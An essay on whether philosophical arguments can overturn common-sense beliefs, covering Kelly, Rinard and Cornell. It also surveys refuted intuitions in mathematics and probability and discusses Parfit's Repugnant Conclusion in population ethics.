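Placing the burden of proof on the philosopher gives common sense only weak protection. It works against a philosopher who says that we should suspend judgment about free will because nobody can prove or disprove it, but not against Merricks, who accepts the burden and offers an argument. Lewis was as conservative as anyone about where philosophy starts, and he still argued that there are countless other worlds just as concrete as ours. A defender of common sense also has to use Moore's comparison between how certain we are of our beliefs and how certain we are of the premises against them. Beliefs that we hold with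 great confidence are unlikely to be the least certain in any conflicting set, so they are unlikely to be the ones we should give up. We might still have to give them up if the premises against them are more certain.

Kelly argues that our starting beliefs have more authority because some of them are knowledge. In his example, Holmes has clues that point to different suspects, and it would be irrational for him to consider only some of the clues. If we know that there are wooden tables, it is just as irrational to ignore that when we judge a theory about what exists. People can't defend their prejudices this way, because a prejudice is not knowledge, although Kelly admits that the two can feel the same to the person who has them.

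Kelly's main target is a philosopher he calls the Moderate, who agrees that we know there are tables but thinks it dogmatic to reject a theory merely because it implies that there are none. The Moderate might point out that people who know something can still be wrong to ignore later evidence. Suppose you have tossed a coin so often that you know it is fair, and then it lands heads many times in a row. It would be absurd to reason that the run must be misleading because you know the coin is fair. Kelly agrees but says, following Harman, that after the run you no longer know the coin is fair. He contrasts this with the letters his family regularly gets for a Frederick Jacobs. A passer-by who opened the mailbox would have evidence that Jacobs lives there, but Kelly rightly ignores the letters because he still knows who lives in his house.

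The Moderate grants that we still know there are tables after hearing Merricks's argument, and so has already conceded that the argument is more like the letters than the run of heads. Someone who knows that there are tables, and sees that a theory rules them out, can surely conclude that the theory is false. Kelly's reasoning therefore works well against the Moderate, but it has little force against Merricks, who makes no such concession.

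Kelly also argues that even if each common-sense belief counted only a little against such theories, the beliefs together would count heavily. He grants that a theory which implies there are no twenty-dollar bills is not much less plausible for also implying there are no ten-dollar bills. But such a theory also implies that there are no islands or tables, and people learn about banknotes, islands and tables in very different ways.

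Beliefs about banknotes, islands and tables provide less independent evidence than their variety suggests. If atoms never make up a further object, these beliefs are all false, but everyone who handled a banknote or landed on an island would still have had the same experiences. Those experiences are varied evidence that there are atoms arranged in all these ways, which Merricks accepts, but much weaker evidence that the atoms make up something more.

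Kelly concedes that reciting common sense to a convinced opponent is pointless and even rude. He imagines a speaker who hands out a list headed "Some Surprising Consequences of My Theory". An audience member who simply denies the listed consequences has broken the rules of discussion. But if the speaker had not noticed them and she pointed them out, much of the room would think she had refuted him. Kelly finds it odd to expect a practice with such rules to lead to the truth, since what counts against a theory should not depend on whether its author thought of it first.

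### Surprising predictions

People have given up common-sense beliefs before. Nearly everyone in some societies once took it for granted that the earth was flat, or that some races were more intelligent than others. Kelly replies that a "Hard Core" of common sense does not vary with time and place, including the belief that a significant number of people have lived on the surface of the earth. The most radical philosophical theories contradict the Hard Core.

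Physics has overturned beliefs that seemed fundamental, but Kelly thinks philosophy poses less of a threat to common sense than science does. Part of his reason is that physicists agree about relativity, whereas philosophers do not agree about any systematic theory of what exists. He thinks science would still be the greater threat even if philosophers stated every premise exactly, never talked past one another and regularly reached agreement, as mathematicians do, because they would still have only arguments and theories to offer. A theory's credibility depends partly on the credibility of its consequences, so a theory that implies that there are no people or trains is much less credible from the start.

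A scientist can overcome such a handicap with a surprising prediction. Suppose you give a theory a credence of only 0.001. The theory makes a certain observation very likely, with a probability of 0.99, and all its rivals make it very unlikely, with a probability of 0.0001. Then someone makes the observation. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, your new credence should be

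(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91.

A second, independent success of this kind would raise your credence in the theory above 0.9999. Although you had thought the theory almost certainly false, your own earlier credences now require you to accept it. People who dislike the theory can also make the observation themselves. Around 1818 Siméon Denis Poisson objected that the wave theory of light implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

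Observation cannot make the theory that there are no chairs more probable. As Kelly remarks, waking up tomorrow to find that we had nowhere to sit would not confirm it. People who accept the theory and people who reject it expect the same experiences, so every observation is equally probable on both views. If an observation has a probability of 0.99 on each view, a theory that starts with a probability of 0.001 stays at 0.001.

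Kelly accepts that if there are no tables, we may have no rational way to find out. He does not count this against his method, because the best scientific methods would also fail in a world where the evidence always misled us. That seems fair, but it means Mooreans cannot count the survival of the belief in tables as a success, since on Kelly's account the belief would have survived whether or not it was true.

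### Special relativity and the preference for simplicity

Rinard argues that physicists did not overturn common sense by observation alone. Her main example is simultaneity. We ordinarily think that if two events happen at the same time, they do so for everyone. Special relativity implies that this is false.

Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, and the light from both strikes reaches a woman standing halfway between them on the embankment at the same moment. She concludes that the strikes were simultaneous. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the light from the front, so it reaches him before the light from the back. If light has the same speed for him as for her, he has to conclude that lightning struck the front first, since he was equally far from both ends. According to special relativity, each is right relative to their own frame of reference,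 and no frame is better than another.

There is a rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, on which one frame is privileged and gets simultaneity absolutely right. Moving clocks slow down and moving objects shrink by exactly the amounts that prevent anyone from finding out which frame it is. No possible experiment could decide between this view and special relativity. Rinard's argument then goes as follows:

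1. Special relativity and the neo-Lorentzian view imply the same observations, but only the neo-Lorentzian view keeps simultaneity absolute.
2. The reason for preferring special relativity is that it is simpler, since it does without a privileged frame.
3. That simpler theories deserve more credence is a philosophical claim.
4. If the belief in absolute simultaneity were more secure than this claim, we should give up the preference for simplicity and accept the neo-Lorentzian view.
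5. We should not do that, so a philosophical claim can be more secure than a common-sense belief.
6. There could therefore be a successful argument against common sense made up entirely of such claims.

She thinks the same is true of scientific arguments in general, because data rarely entail a theory, and someone determined to save common sense can always construct a rival theory that fits the data.

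A calculation of the kind Kelly uses supports her view that the philosophical claim is important. Suppose someone gives classical physics a credence of 0.9989, special relativity 0.001 and the neo-Lorentzian view 0.0001. They then observe something that had a probability of 0.99 on both of the new theories and 0.0001 on classical physics. Their credence in special relativity rises to 0.83, and their credence in absolute simultaneity, which is part of the other two theories, falls to 0.17. If they had instead started with 0.0001 for special relativity and 0.001 for the neo-Lorentzian view, the same observation would have left special relativity at 0.08 and absolute simultaneity at 0.92. Classical physics becomes improbable either way. Whether the common-sense belief in absolute simultaneity does too depends on how much credence each new theory deserved beforehand, which is the subject of the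 claim about simplicity.

Step 6 is weaker than it looks. Rinard says an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, but it can be weaker, because doubts about several premises add up. Even if each of three premises is slightly more probable than a common-sense belief, the probability that all three are true may be much lower than the probability of the belief. But Rinard claims only that a successful argument is possible, and it is if the premises are secure enough.

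One objection is that we trust scientists' philosophical assumptions because science has been so successful. Every time we cross a bridge we get some evidence that scientists know what they are doing, and philosophers have no such record. Rinard replies that the very first scientist, with all the evidence for special relativity but no tradition behind her, could still reasonably prefer the simpler theory and give up absolute simultaneity. Rinard replies similarly to the objection that philosophers disagree about their premises, since a lone scientist could be right to accept relativity even if most of her colleagues found it absurd.

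The first scientist would probably have *some* reason to prefer the simpler theory. It is less clear that she could be as confident as today's physicists, who have many times seen later experiments favour the simpler of two theories. If their confidence comes partly from those cases, then the philosophical claim that outweighed common sense had a good deal of experience behind it.

### Whether hands are safer than simultaneity

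A Moorean can also object that the belief in absolute simultaneity was never as certain as the belief that we have hands. Perhaps it was only a widely held opinion, like the belief that the sun goes round the earth, and even science could not overturn beliefs in the Hard Core. Rinard thinks this is a good point and gives two kinds of reply.

She first suggests that relativity does contradict beliefs as ordinary as the belief that we have hands. When she says that she and Andrew are brushing their teeth at the same time, she means at the same time absolutely, not just relative to some frame of reference. Likewise, since the earth moves, her bed is not where it was yesterday.

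These examples are not very convincing. Someone who says that the bed is where it was yesterday probably means that nobody has moved it across the room. In the toothbrushing example, suppose Andrew stands two metres away and a train passes at fifty metres per second. For the passengers, two brush strokes that are simultaneous in the bathroom could be about a millionth of a billionth of a second apart. No one's ordinary plans have ever depended on such a difference. People can give up the claim that simultaneity is absolute and keep practically everything they used it for, but they could not do the same with the claim that they have hands.

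Her other reply is stronger, because it concerns hands directly. Imagine that doctors can cure cancer with a drug made from human hands. You agree to donate yours, and a reliable source tells you that surgeons will replace them with artificial ones that look and feel identical. When you wake up, your hands seem the same as before. Rinard says that you should now believe you have no real hands. Or suppose that one morning a line of text appears across the bottom of your visual field, stating that you are a brain in a vat and then correctly predicting your experiences. She thinks you should believe it. In both cases another hypothesis also fits what you observe, for example that the doctors lied and never operated. To reject it, you have to rely on a philosophical claim about which hypothesis your evidence supports better.

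So a philosophical claim can help defeat even the belief that one has hands. But these stories also contain the kind of evidence Kelly asked for, striking observations that would have been very unlikely if the common-sense belief were true. The philosophical claims they need are also modest, similar to ones people rely on all the time when deciding whether to trust a hospital.

The sceptic has no such observation to rely on. One of the sceptic's premises is that the appearance of a hand is no evidence that you have a hand rather than being a brain in a vat, because you would have the same appearance either way. Rinard finds this premise, if anything, more obviously right than the preference for simplicity.

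Even if the premise is true, it does not by itself lead to scepticism. It implies that the appearance of a hand does not change the relative probability of the two hypotheses. If you were entitled to think the vat very unlikely before you looked, you still are afterwards. The sceptic must also argue that you were not entitled to think this, and here the preference for simplicity may help common sense. To produce the appearance of a hand, the scientists need both the vat and a machine that keeps track of everything a real hand would do.

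Rinard does not conclude that the sceptic wins. In other work she argues that accepting scepticism would be irrational, since it ends in distrust of all complex reasoning, including the reasoning that led to it. What she claims here is that we cannot dismiss a sceptical argument just because its premises are philosophical and its conclusion is absurd. (She and Kelly also disagree about whether one general principle can defeat many judgments about cases.)

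Her argument may count more against belief in tables than against belief in hands. The view that there are tables and the view that there are only atoms arranged in the shape of tables imply the same observations, just as the two theories of simultaneity do, and the second view includes fewer things. If we should reject a privileged frame because it makes no difference to any observation, perhaps we should reject tables too.

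A defender of tables can reply that the cases differ. The neo-Lorentzian has to add a fact to physics, about which frame is privileged, that no other fact settles. A believer in tables adds no physical fact, because once you know where all the atoms are and how they hold together, you know where the tables are. Physicists' choice of relativity does little to answer the philosophical question of whether a theory is worse for containing more objects when those objects come with facts that everyone accepts. The analogy seems to me weakest here, so relativity gives someone with a credence of 0.999 in tables no strong reason to lower it very far.

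### Keeping the words and dropping the tables

Some philosophers who deny that there are tables try to avoid choosing between common sense and their arguments by saying that "there are tables" is still true, properly understood. Cornell (2021), in *Salvaging Truth from Ontological Scrap*, argues that these proposals contradict common sense too. He does not believe in ordinary objects himself, so this conclusion does not favour his own view.

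The older method is to paraphrase. "The sun moves across the sky" is false, but it is much better than "the sun is made of cheese", because it is close to a true statement about the earth's rotation. Similarly, some philosophers hold that "there is a table in the room" is false but close to the truth that there are particles in the room arranged in the shape of a table. Cornell objects that the statement is still false. Others hold that the statement about particles is what people really mean when they talk about tables, which makes the ordinary statement true but implies that people are wrong about what they mean.

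More recent proposals aim to keep both the truth and the meaning of ordinary statements. John Heil asks us to arrange three matches in a triangle. "This is a triangle" is then true, and the matches in that arrangement make it true without any further object. Heil thinks particles make statements about the matches true in the same way. Ross Cameron similarly says that tables exist but do not *really* exist, meaning that "there are tables" is true but something other than tables makes it true.

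Terry Horgan and Matjaž Potrč go further and hold that there is only one material object, the whole world. They imagine a world consisting of a single jelly without parts, denser in some places than in others. They think it would be true to say that this world has lumps, because the statement corresponds to how the density varies, even though there are no separate things for the word "lumps" to refer to. They think our talk of tables and planets is true in the same indirect way.

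Cornell tests these ideas on an ordinary man named Terry, who says that there are ten biscuits in the tin. Terry would be astonished to hear that this is false, and just as astonished to hear that it is strictly and literally true even though there aren't really any biscuits. He draws no distinction between there being biscuits and there really being biscuits, and he thinks his statement is true *because* the biscuits are there.

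Horgan and Potrč could reply that they would never say this to Terry. They think the standards for speaking truly are strict only in philosophical discussion, so in a kitchen they can agree that there really are biscuits. Cornell accepts that standards shift but points out that people normally know when they do. If a dinner guest insists that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221b Baker Street, and you object that nobody of that name has ever lived there, the guest will be annoyed but will admit it. If you object that Holmes wore no hat because, strictly speaking, there are no hats, the other guests will think you have gone mad.

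Cameron would say that philosophers who deny that there are tables are speaking a special language suited to describing the basic structure of reality, and that Terry has no beliefs in that language for them to contradict. Cornell replies that Terry will want to know what their sentence means, and that they will eventually have to tell him that his own words do not describe the world as it really is, which he also does not believe.

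Cornell is guessing at what Terry would say and offers no survey to support him, but the guess is plausible. He concludes that philosophers who deny ordinary objects must admit, as he does, that their view is counterintuitive, and that anyone who thinks common sense should strictly limit philosophy must reject all such views.

They could still question how much of Terry's confidence is in the claim they deny. Terry can open the tin, count to ten and eat what he finds. This supports his near certainty that the tin holds ten biscuit-shaped arrangements of particles, but it does not test whether each arrangement makes up a further object. He has probably never considered that question separately. If he did, he might be less sure that the arrangements make up further objects than that the tin holds biscuits, and he would then have to become less sure of the biscuits or more sure of the further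 objects.

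## The record where the right answer is known

Nobody can check whether Terry's biscuits are objects in addition to their particles, so mathematics and probability are better places to compare intuition with argument. People have strong intuitions in those fields too, and proofs or calculations have settled many of the questions.

### A condition that defines no set

The naive comprehension axiom, which states that every condition defines a set, is one of the best-known refuted intuitions. It still seems true to Bealer, although he knows it is false. The condition of not being a member of oneself looks like it should define a set. The set of teacups meets this condition, because that set is not a teacup. The set of everything that isn't a teacup fails it, because that set is not a teacup either and so *is* a member of itself. But the set of everything that meets the condition would be a member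 of itself if and only if it was not, so there is no such set.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* notes that this reasoning needs no theory of sets. For the same logical reason, no villager can be a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. People easily accept that there is no such barber, since nobody had felt sure that there was one.

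Bertrand Russell found the paradox in 1901 and wrote to Gottlob Frege about it in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was in press. Frege had derived the claim that every concept has a set of instances from a principle that sounds even more harmless, which he called basic law V. Under this law, two concepts have the same set of instances if and only if exactly the same things fall under both. Frege replied that the law was false, and hastily added an appendix to the book.

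In modern set theory, a condition can only pick out members of an existing set. Given a set X, one can form the set of the members of X that are not members of themselves. If this new set were a member of X, the contradiction would return, so it is not. Therefore no set contains everything. Russell had been convinced that one did, and he spent years looking for another solution.

### Three doors and a host who knows

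In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the others. You pick a door. The host opens another one, which has a goat behind it, and asks if you want to switch to the remaining door. The answer depends on his rules, which *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* states. He knows where the car is, always opens a door that you did not pick and that hides a goat, and then offers you the switch.

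Switching doors wins two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference, because two doors are left and the car could be behind either. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* cites an experiment in which 87 per cent of people new to the problem kept their first door. In 300 games, your first door hides the car about 100 times, and switching loses. In the other 200 or so, your first door hides a goat, so the host has to show you the only other goat, and switching gets you the car. The mathematician Paul Erdős refused to believe that switching helps until he saw a computer simulation.

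If the host has instead forgotten where the car is and opens one of the other two doors at random, he reveals the car by accident in about 100 of the 200 games in which you picked a goat. That leaves about 200 games in which he reveals a goat, and switching wins about 100 of them, so for this host the popular answer is correct. In both versions you see an open door with a goat behind it, but the first host's choice of door depends on where the car is. People seem to miss this when they rely on intuition.

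People can go wrong in other ways. In *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research since 2000 and found possible causes of error at every phase of the game, each enough on its own to produce a wrong answer.

### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first. They called this mistake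 the conjunction fallacy.

To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate how probable each statement was on a nine-point scale, which gives people no reason to read it that way. In this group, 82 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Fewer people made the mistake when asked which statement they would bet on to win ten dollars (56 per cent), or when the raters were graduate students who had taken several statistics courses (36 per cent).

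Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, objected that this isn't a mistake in probability. On the frequentist view, which he described as dominant among statisticians, probabilities are long-run frequencies, and probability theory doesn't apply to whether one particular woman is a bank teller. He also argued that people reason well when the question is about frequencies. Klaus Fiedler had asked people how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. Only 22 per cent gave the higher number to the feminist bank tellers, and 17 per cent did so when he varied the total.

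The frequentist defence doesn't help the students who bet on the feminist bank teller. A bet on "bank teller" pays out whenever the other bet does, and you don't need a theory of probability to see that. Tversky and Kahneman also ran an experiment with a die, and frequentists accept that die rolls have probabilities. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and would be rolled 20 times. Students chose a sequence and could win 25 dollars if it turned up. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. Whenever the longer sequence turns up, so does the shorter one. But the longer one looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65 per cent of the 125 students who played for real money chose it.

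Gigerenzer's psychological claim has held up better, though asking about frequencies does not fully remove the error. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people online about 100 people like Linda. Those estimating how many were bank tellers guessed about 10 on average, while those estimating how many were both bank tellers and feminists guessed about 19. The effect did not appear when the same people read about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. They guessed 18 Republicans and 15 who were both Republicans and artists.

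*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent replication, surveyed 2,058 Americans. On a six-point scale, people who judged the feminist bank teller gave a higher probability on average than people who judged the plain bank teller. The effect appeared again when the researchers repeated the question a few weeks later.

In both of these large studies, each person judged only one of the two statements, so nobody contradicted themselves. The studies show that adding a fitting detail makes a description seem more probable, but they don't show how many people would still get it wrong when they saw both statements. Most of the evidence on that still comes from older, smaller experiments.

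Some people make the mistake even when they have all the numbers. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making*, describe a game played with bags of ten chips. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag with two blue chips. A team of two wins only if both members draw blue, one from a bag with eight blue chips and the other from a bag with two. The single player's chance is 0.2 and the team's is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In an earlier experiment they cite, 29 per cent of adults picked the team. In their own three studies, adults who made more mistakes about chips also tended to make more mistakes about people like Linda. Thinking aloud reduced the mistakes about people but not those about chips.

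### The price of a ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so x is 0.05 and the ball costs five cents.

In 2005 the psychologist Shane Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions like this one, each with a tempting wrong answer. He gave it to more than 3,000 people, mostly American university students. A third got none right, and 17 per cent got all three. The Americans in Toubia and colleagues' survey took a four-question version and got two right on average.

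Hardly anyone defends ten cents as the answer to the bat-and-ball problem after doing the addition. Earlier studies, which Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues set out to extend to French speakers, found that a short explanation in plain words can also improve how people do on problems of this kind. The problem differs in this way from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the lines still look unequal however often one measures them.

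### Achilles and the tortoise

In the fifth century BC Zeno of Elea argued that Achilles, a very fast runner, can never catch a tortoise that has a head start:

1. To catch the tortoise, Achilles must first reach the place where it started.
2. By then it has moved on, so he must reach its new place, and by then it has moved on again, and so on without end.
3. So to catch it he must complete infinitely many stages.
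4. Nobody can complete infinitely many stages.
5. So Achilles never catches the tortoise.

Suppose that the tortoise starts 100 metres ahead and that Achilles runs ten times as fast. The stages are then 100 metres, 10 metres, 1 metre, 0.1 metres and so on, and their sum is

100 / (1 − 1/10) ≈ 111.1 metres.

If Achilles runs at ten metres per second, the stages take 10 seconds, 1 second, 0.1 seconds and so on, which adds up to about 11.1 seconds. Step 4 is false when the stages are this short, because infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Zeno has shown that Achilles is behind at the start of every stage, but all the stages are over after about 11.1 seconds, and Zeno's description does not cover what happens then.

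The Greeks knew that fast runners overtake slow ones. Aristotle replied to Zeno that time can be divided as endlessly as distance, which is a good part of the answer, though he later thought it incomplete. Mathematicians had no exact definition of the sum of an infinite series until the nineteenth century, and some philosophers still find it puzzling that anyone could finish an endless list of tasks. For more than two thousand years, people rightly rejected Zeno's conclusion, as a Moorean would advise, even though they could not say precisely what was wrong with his argument.

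Zeno's opponents could watch a race, an advantage that people defending the existence of tables lack. They defeated his argument mostly by observation. Intuition partly supported Zeno, since the only reason to accept step 4 is that it seems right.

### A proof that lasted eleven years

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, a student in London, noticed that four colours seemed enough for any map if regions that share a border must differ in colour. Alfred Kempe, a barrister and mathematician, published a proof of this in 1879.

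Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He removed such a region, and four colours were enough for the rest, because it is a smaller map. He then put the region back. If its neighbours used only three colours, it could have the fourth. If they used all four, he freed one by exchanging two colours, say red and green, throughout a connected patch of the map. This exchange never gives two bordering regions the same colour.

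When the region had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two exchanges. Each is harmless on its own, and he assumed they are harmless together. Mathematicians had accepted the proof for eleven years when, in 1890, Percy Heawood published a map on which making both exchanges gives two bordering regions the same colour.

The theorem was still true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a refined version of Kempe's method, using a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of regions. Much like Gettier's Smith with his ten coins, a mathematician who believed the theorem in 1885 because of Kempe's proof had a true and well-supported belief that rested on a mistake.

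### Where the errors were and who found them

Intuition failed with infinite collections, with unfamiliar structures such as sets that contain themselves, and with probabilities that depend on how someone got the evidence. People rarely deal with any of these in ordinary life, whereas they have often seen one runner overtake another. Rinard's example of the even numbers, which seem fewer than the whole numbers until one pairs them off, fits this pattern. The bat-and-ball problem fits less well, since people handle prices every day. People seem to get that one wrong because an easy answer comes to mind before they have checked it.

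Zeno and Kempe each went wrong at a step that was easy to overlook. Kempe explained how a single exchange of colours works but gave little thought to doing two. A reader who checks such an argument line by line for doubtful claims can easily miss the error, because it lies in something nobody thought needed defending. Frege, by contrast, stated his law V openly as an axiom, but he still did not see that it was false until Russell wrote to him.

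Mistakes were usually corrected by analysis, whether they lay in the intuition or in the argument. Russell refuted an intuition with a few lines of logic, and counting cases solves the three-doors problem. Heawood refuted Kempe's proof with a counterexample, and Gettier refuted the theory that knowledge is justified true belief in the same way. But Gettier's counterexample relies on the judgment that Smith lacks knowledge, and we can't check that judgment as we can check the colours on Heawood's map.

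These cases don't show that one should generally side with the argument against the intuition, because the mistakes also came from arguments. "Two doors are left, so the chances are equal" is a short argument, and Kempe's proof is an argument too. More careful arguments corrected them, with steps that other people could verify one at a time. Those steps still have to seem right to whoever checks them, but each is much simpler than the question it helps to answer. Philosophers often cannot break a question down this far. For example, Merricks's premise that a baseball would have to be something in addition to its atoms is about as hard to assess as his conclusion.

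### Why famous errors give no error rate

Cases like these do not show that intuition is unreliable, or that it is less reliable than argument, because a list of errors contains only some of a source's false verdicts and none of its true ones. Suppose that one person has 10,000 mathematical intuitions, of which 20 are false, and another has 10,000, of which 2,000 are false. A list of 20 astonishing mistakes could come from either person, even though the second is wrong 100 times as often.

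The list leaves out successes because few people find them interesting. Euclid proved that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. According to the ancient commentator Proclus, the Epicureans laughed at him for proving what even a donkey knows, since a donkey at one corner of a triangle will walk straight to hay at another rather than go round by the third. The proof agreed with the intuition, but hardly anyone remembers it as a point in intuition's favour. Similarly, Kempe's proof is famous because it failed, while thousands of sound proofs from the same decades are known only to specialists. Leaving out successes could make a source look worse than it is, but the list also leaves out errors that nobody has found yet, which could make a source look better.

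The percentages from experiments have a similar problem. Tversky and Kahneman wrote Linda's description to fit a feminist and not a bank teller. The 85 per cent error rate among students therefore measures how people do on a question designed to mislead them, not how often they misjudge probabilities in general. Chandrashekar and colleagues also took James's description from earlier research, but hardly anyone made the same mistake about him. The questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test were likewise chosen because they have tempting wrong answers.

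Experiments can still show what makes an error more or less common if they change one thing about a question and keep the rest the same. Although the Linda problem is not a typical case, it shows that asking about numbers of women cuts the error rate from 85 per cent to about 20.

Estimating an error rate would require questions that nobody had picked for their difficulty. Gigerenzer reports an experiment in which people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and stated how confident they were. Their average confidence was 67 per cent, but they were right only 52 per cent of the time. Psychologists had long taken such gaps as proof that people are overconfident, but the gap almost disappeared when he and his colleagues drew German cities at random and asked which city in each pair was larger. Earlier researchers had apparently favoured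 questions on which the obvious clue leads to the wrong answer.

Doing the same for philosophy would require a random sample of philosophical questions with known answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intuition makes the related point that charging intuition with general unreliability requires many cases in which we have good reason to think an intuition false. Russell's paradox provides one such case, but it has no obvious bearing on how often people are right about surgeons or stopped clocks.

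## Moral beliefs that seem obvious but conflict

No one can look up the right answers in ethics, but philosophers can still find mistakes by deriving a contradiction from beliefs that seem obvious, as Russell did with Frege's logic. The best-known example is a population paradox that the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1982.

### Two thousand people at 60

Let a number stand for someone's welfare, meaning how well their life as a whole goes for them. A life at 100 is wonderful, a life at 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and a life below 0 is bad for the person who lives it. Here are three possible populations, which we suppose differ only in welfare.

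| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 10 | 110,000 | 55 |
| B | 2,000 at 60 | 120,000 | 60 |

A+ is A with another thousand people, whose lives are modest but worth living. They take nothing from the first thousand. It is hard to see how their existence could make things worse, so A+ seems at least as good as A.

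B has as many people as A+, with higher total and average wellbeing and no inequality, so B seems better than A+. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.

Yet many people who compare A and B directly think A is better. Parfit (1996) found this belief easier to give up than the two comparisons with A+, though he thought it hard to believe that things would be better if there were twice as many people, all worse off.

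The same reasoning applies to B. We add 2,000 people at 6, and then put everyone at 36, which is above the new average of 33. Each round doubles the population and lowers welfare by 40 per cent. After ten rounds there are 1,024,000 people at about 0.6, and this population is supposedly better than A. Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The reasoning is valid, and *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) sets it out in a form that a computer can check.

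Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, needs only two comparisons. His argument is therefore less open than a chain of ten rounds to the suspicion that it exploits a habit of treating small changes as if they did not matter. He starts with a million people at 100. He raises them all to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1. Then he puts all 100 million at 3, which is above the previous average of 2.

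Huemer's version also fixes a weakness in Parfit's argument. Parfit thought A+ might be not worse than A without being at least as good, much as a career in surgery may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a career in music. In that case B is still not worse than A, which is enough for a paradox, but B may not be better than A either, and the later rounds can no longer be chained together. In Huemer's version, everyone in the original population gains, and the newcomers have lives worth living. Anyone who appeals to imprecise comparisons to avoid the conclusion would have to deny that this change makes things better.

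### What each way out costs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight kinds of response, one of which is to accept the conclusion. Huemer and the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö both accept it. To support the step of adding people, Huemer uses a further principle that one population is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest. Adding people meets this condition because the 99 million newcomers would rather live at a welfare level of 1 than not exist, and the original million would rather be at 101 than 100.

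He also gives reasons to distrust the feeling of repugnance. People may really be asking which world they would rather live in. They also cannot picture the difference between a million people and a billion, or see how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if you could fold it in half fifty times, and hardly anyone guesses anything close.

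Parfit (2016) replied that people believe *no* number of lives barely worth living would be better, and that they can understand this belief without picturing any particular number. He is right that they can understand it, but Huemer questions whether the belief is reliable. A person who feels much the same about a million lives as about a billion is poorly placed to judge that no number could be enough.

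Tännsjö's defence, quoted in *The Repugnant Conclusion is not a problem for the total view*, is that most of us can have a life worth experiencing once our basic needs are met, and that however lucky we are, we rarely rise above this level. If so, the huge population in the Repugnant Conclusion lives roughly as people in rich countries do. But few people who like their lives will accept that those lives are barely worth experiencing.

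The American philosopher Larry Temkin suggests denying that "better than" is transitive, so that B can be better than A+, and A+ better than A, without B being better than A. He thinks the factors that matter in a comparison can depend on which outcomes we compare. The inequality in A+ arose only because extra people exist, and it seems to do no harm when we compare A+ with A. But it does count against A+ when we compare A+ with B, where the same number of people could be equal and better off on average. If so, both verdicts can be right and A can still be better than B.

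The usual objection is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers Huemer's mixed population to his original one, the huge equal population to the mixed one, and the original to the huge one. If they start with a ticket for the original population, they will pay a penny to swap it for the mixed one, another penny to swap that for the huge one, and a third to get the original back. They have then lost three pence and gained nothing, and the same preferences would lead them to repeat the trades.

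Defenders of intransitivity reply that it may not always be rational to choose the better of two options. A person who foresees the whole series of trades can also refuse the first. Huemer says these defenders' only reason for rejecting the rule "choose the better option" is intransitivity itself.

He has another argument that involves no trading. Suppose K, L, M and N are unrelated goods, and K is better than L, L than M, M than N, and N than K. Having K and M together seems better than having L and N together, because K is better than L and M is better than N. But having L and N together also seems better, because L is better than M and N is better than K. To avoid this contradiction, someone who thinks such circles exist has to deny that better parts make a better whole even when the parts are unrelated.

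Most opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion instead deny that adding people with good lives is harmless. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, counts the addition as worse because it lowers the average from 100 in A to 55 in A+. But suppose we can add either those thousand people at 10 or one person at −10, whose life is worse than no life at all. Adding the one person leaves the average at about 99.9. The theory therefore implies what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion, that it is better to create one person who suffers than a thousand whose lives are worth living.

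Another proposal is that a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some critical level, say 30, and makes the world worse if its welfare is below that level. Each person then counts for their welfare minus 30. A scores 70,000, B scores 60,000 and A+ scores 50,000, which is the ranking many people wanted. But 7,000 people at 10 score −140,000, while a thousand tormented people at −100 score −130,000, so on this theory a world of people with lives worth living can be worse than a world of people in torment.

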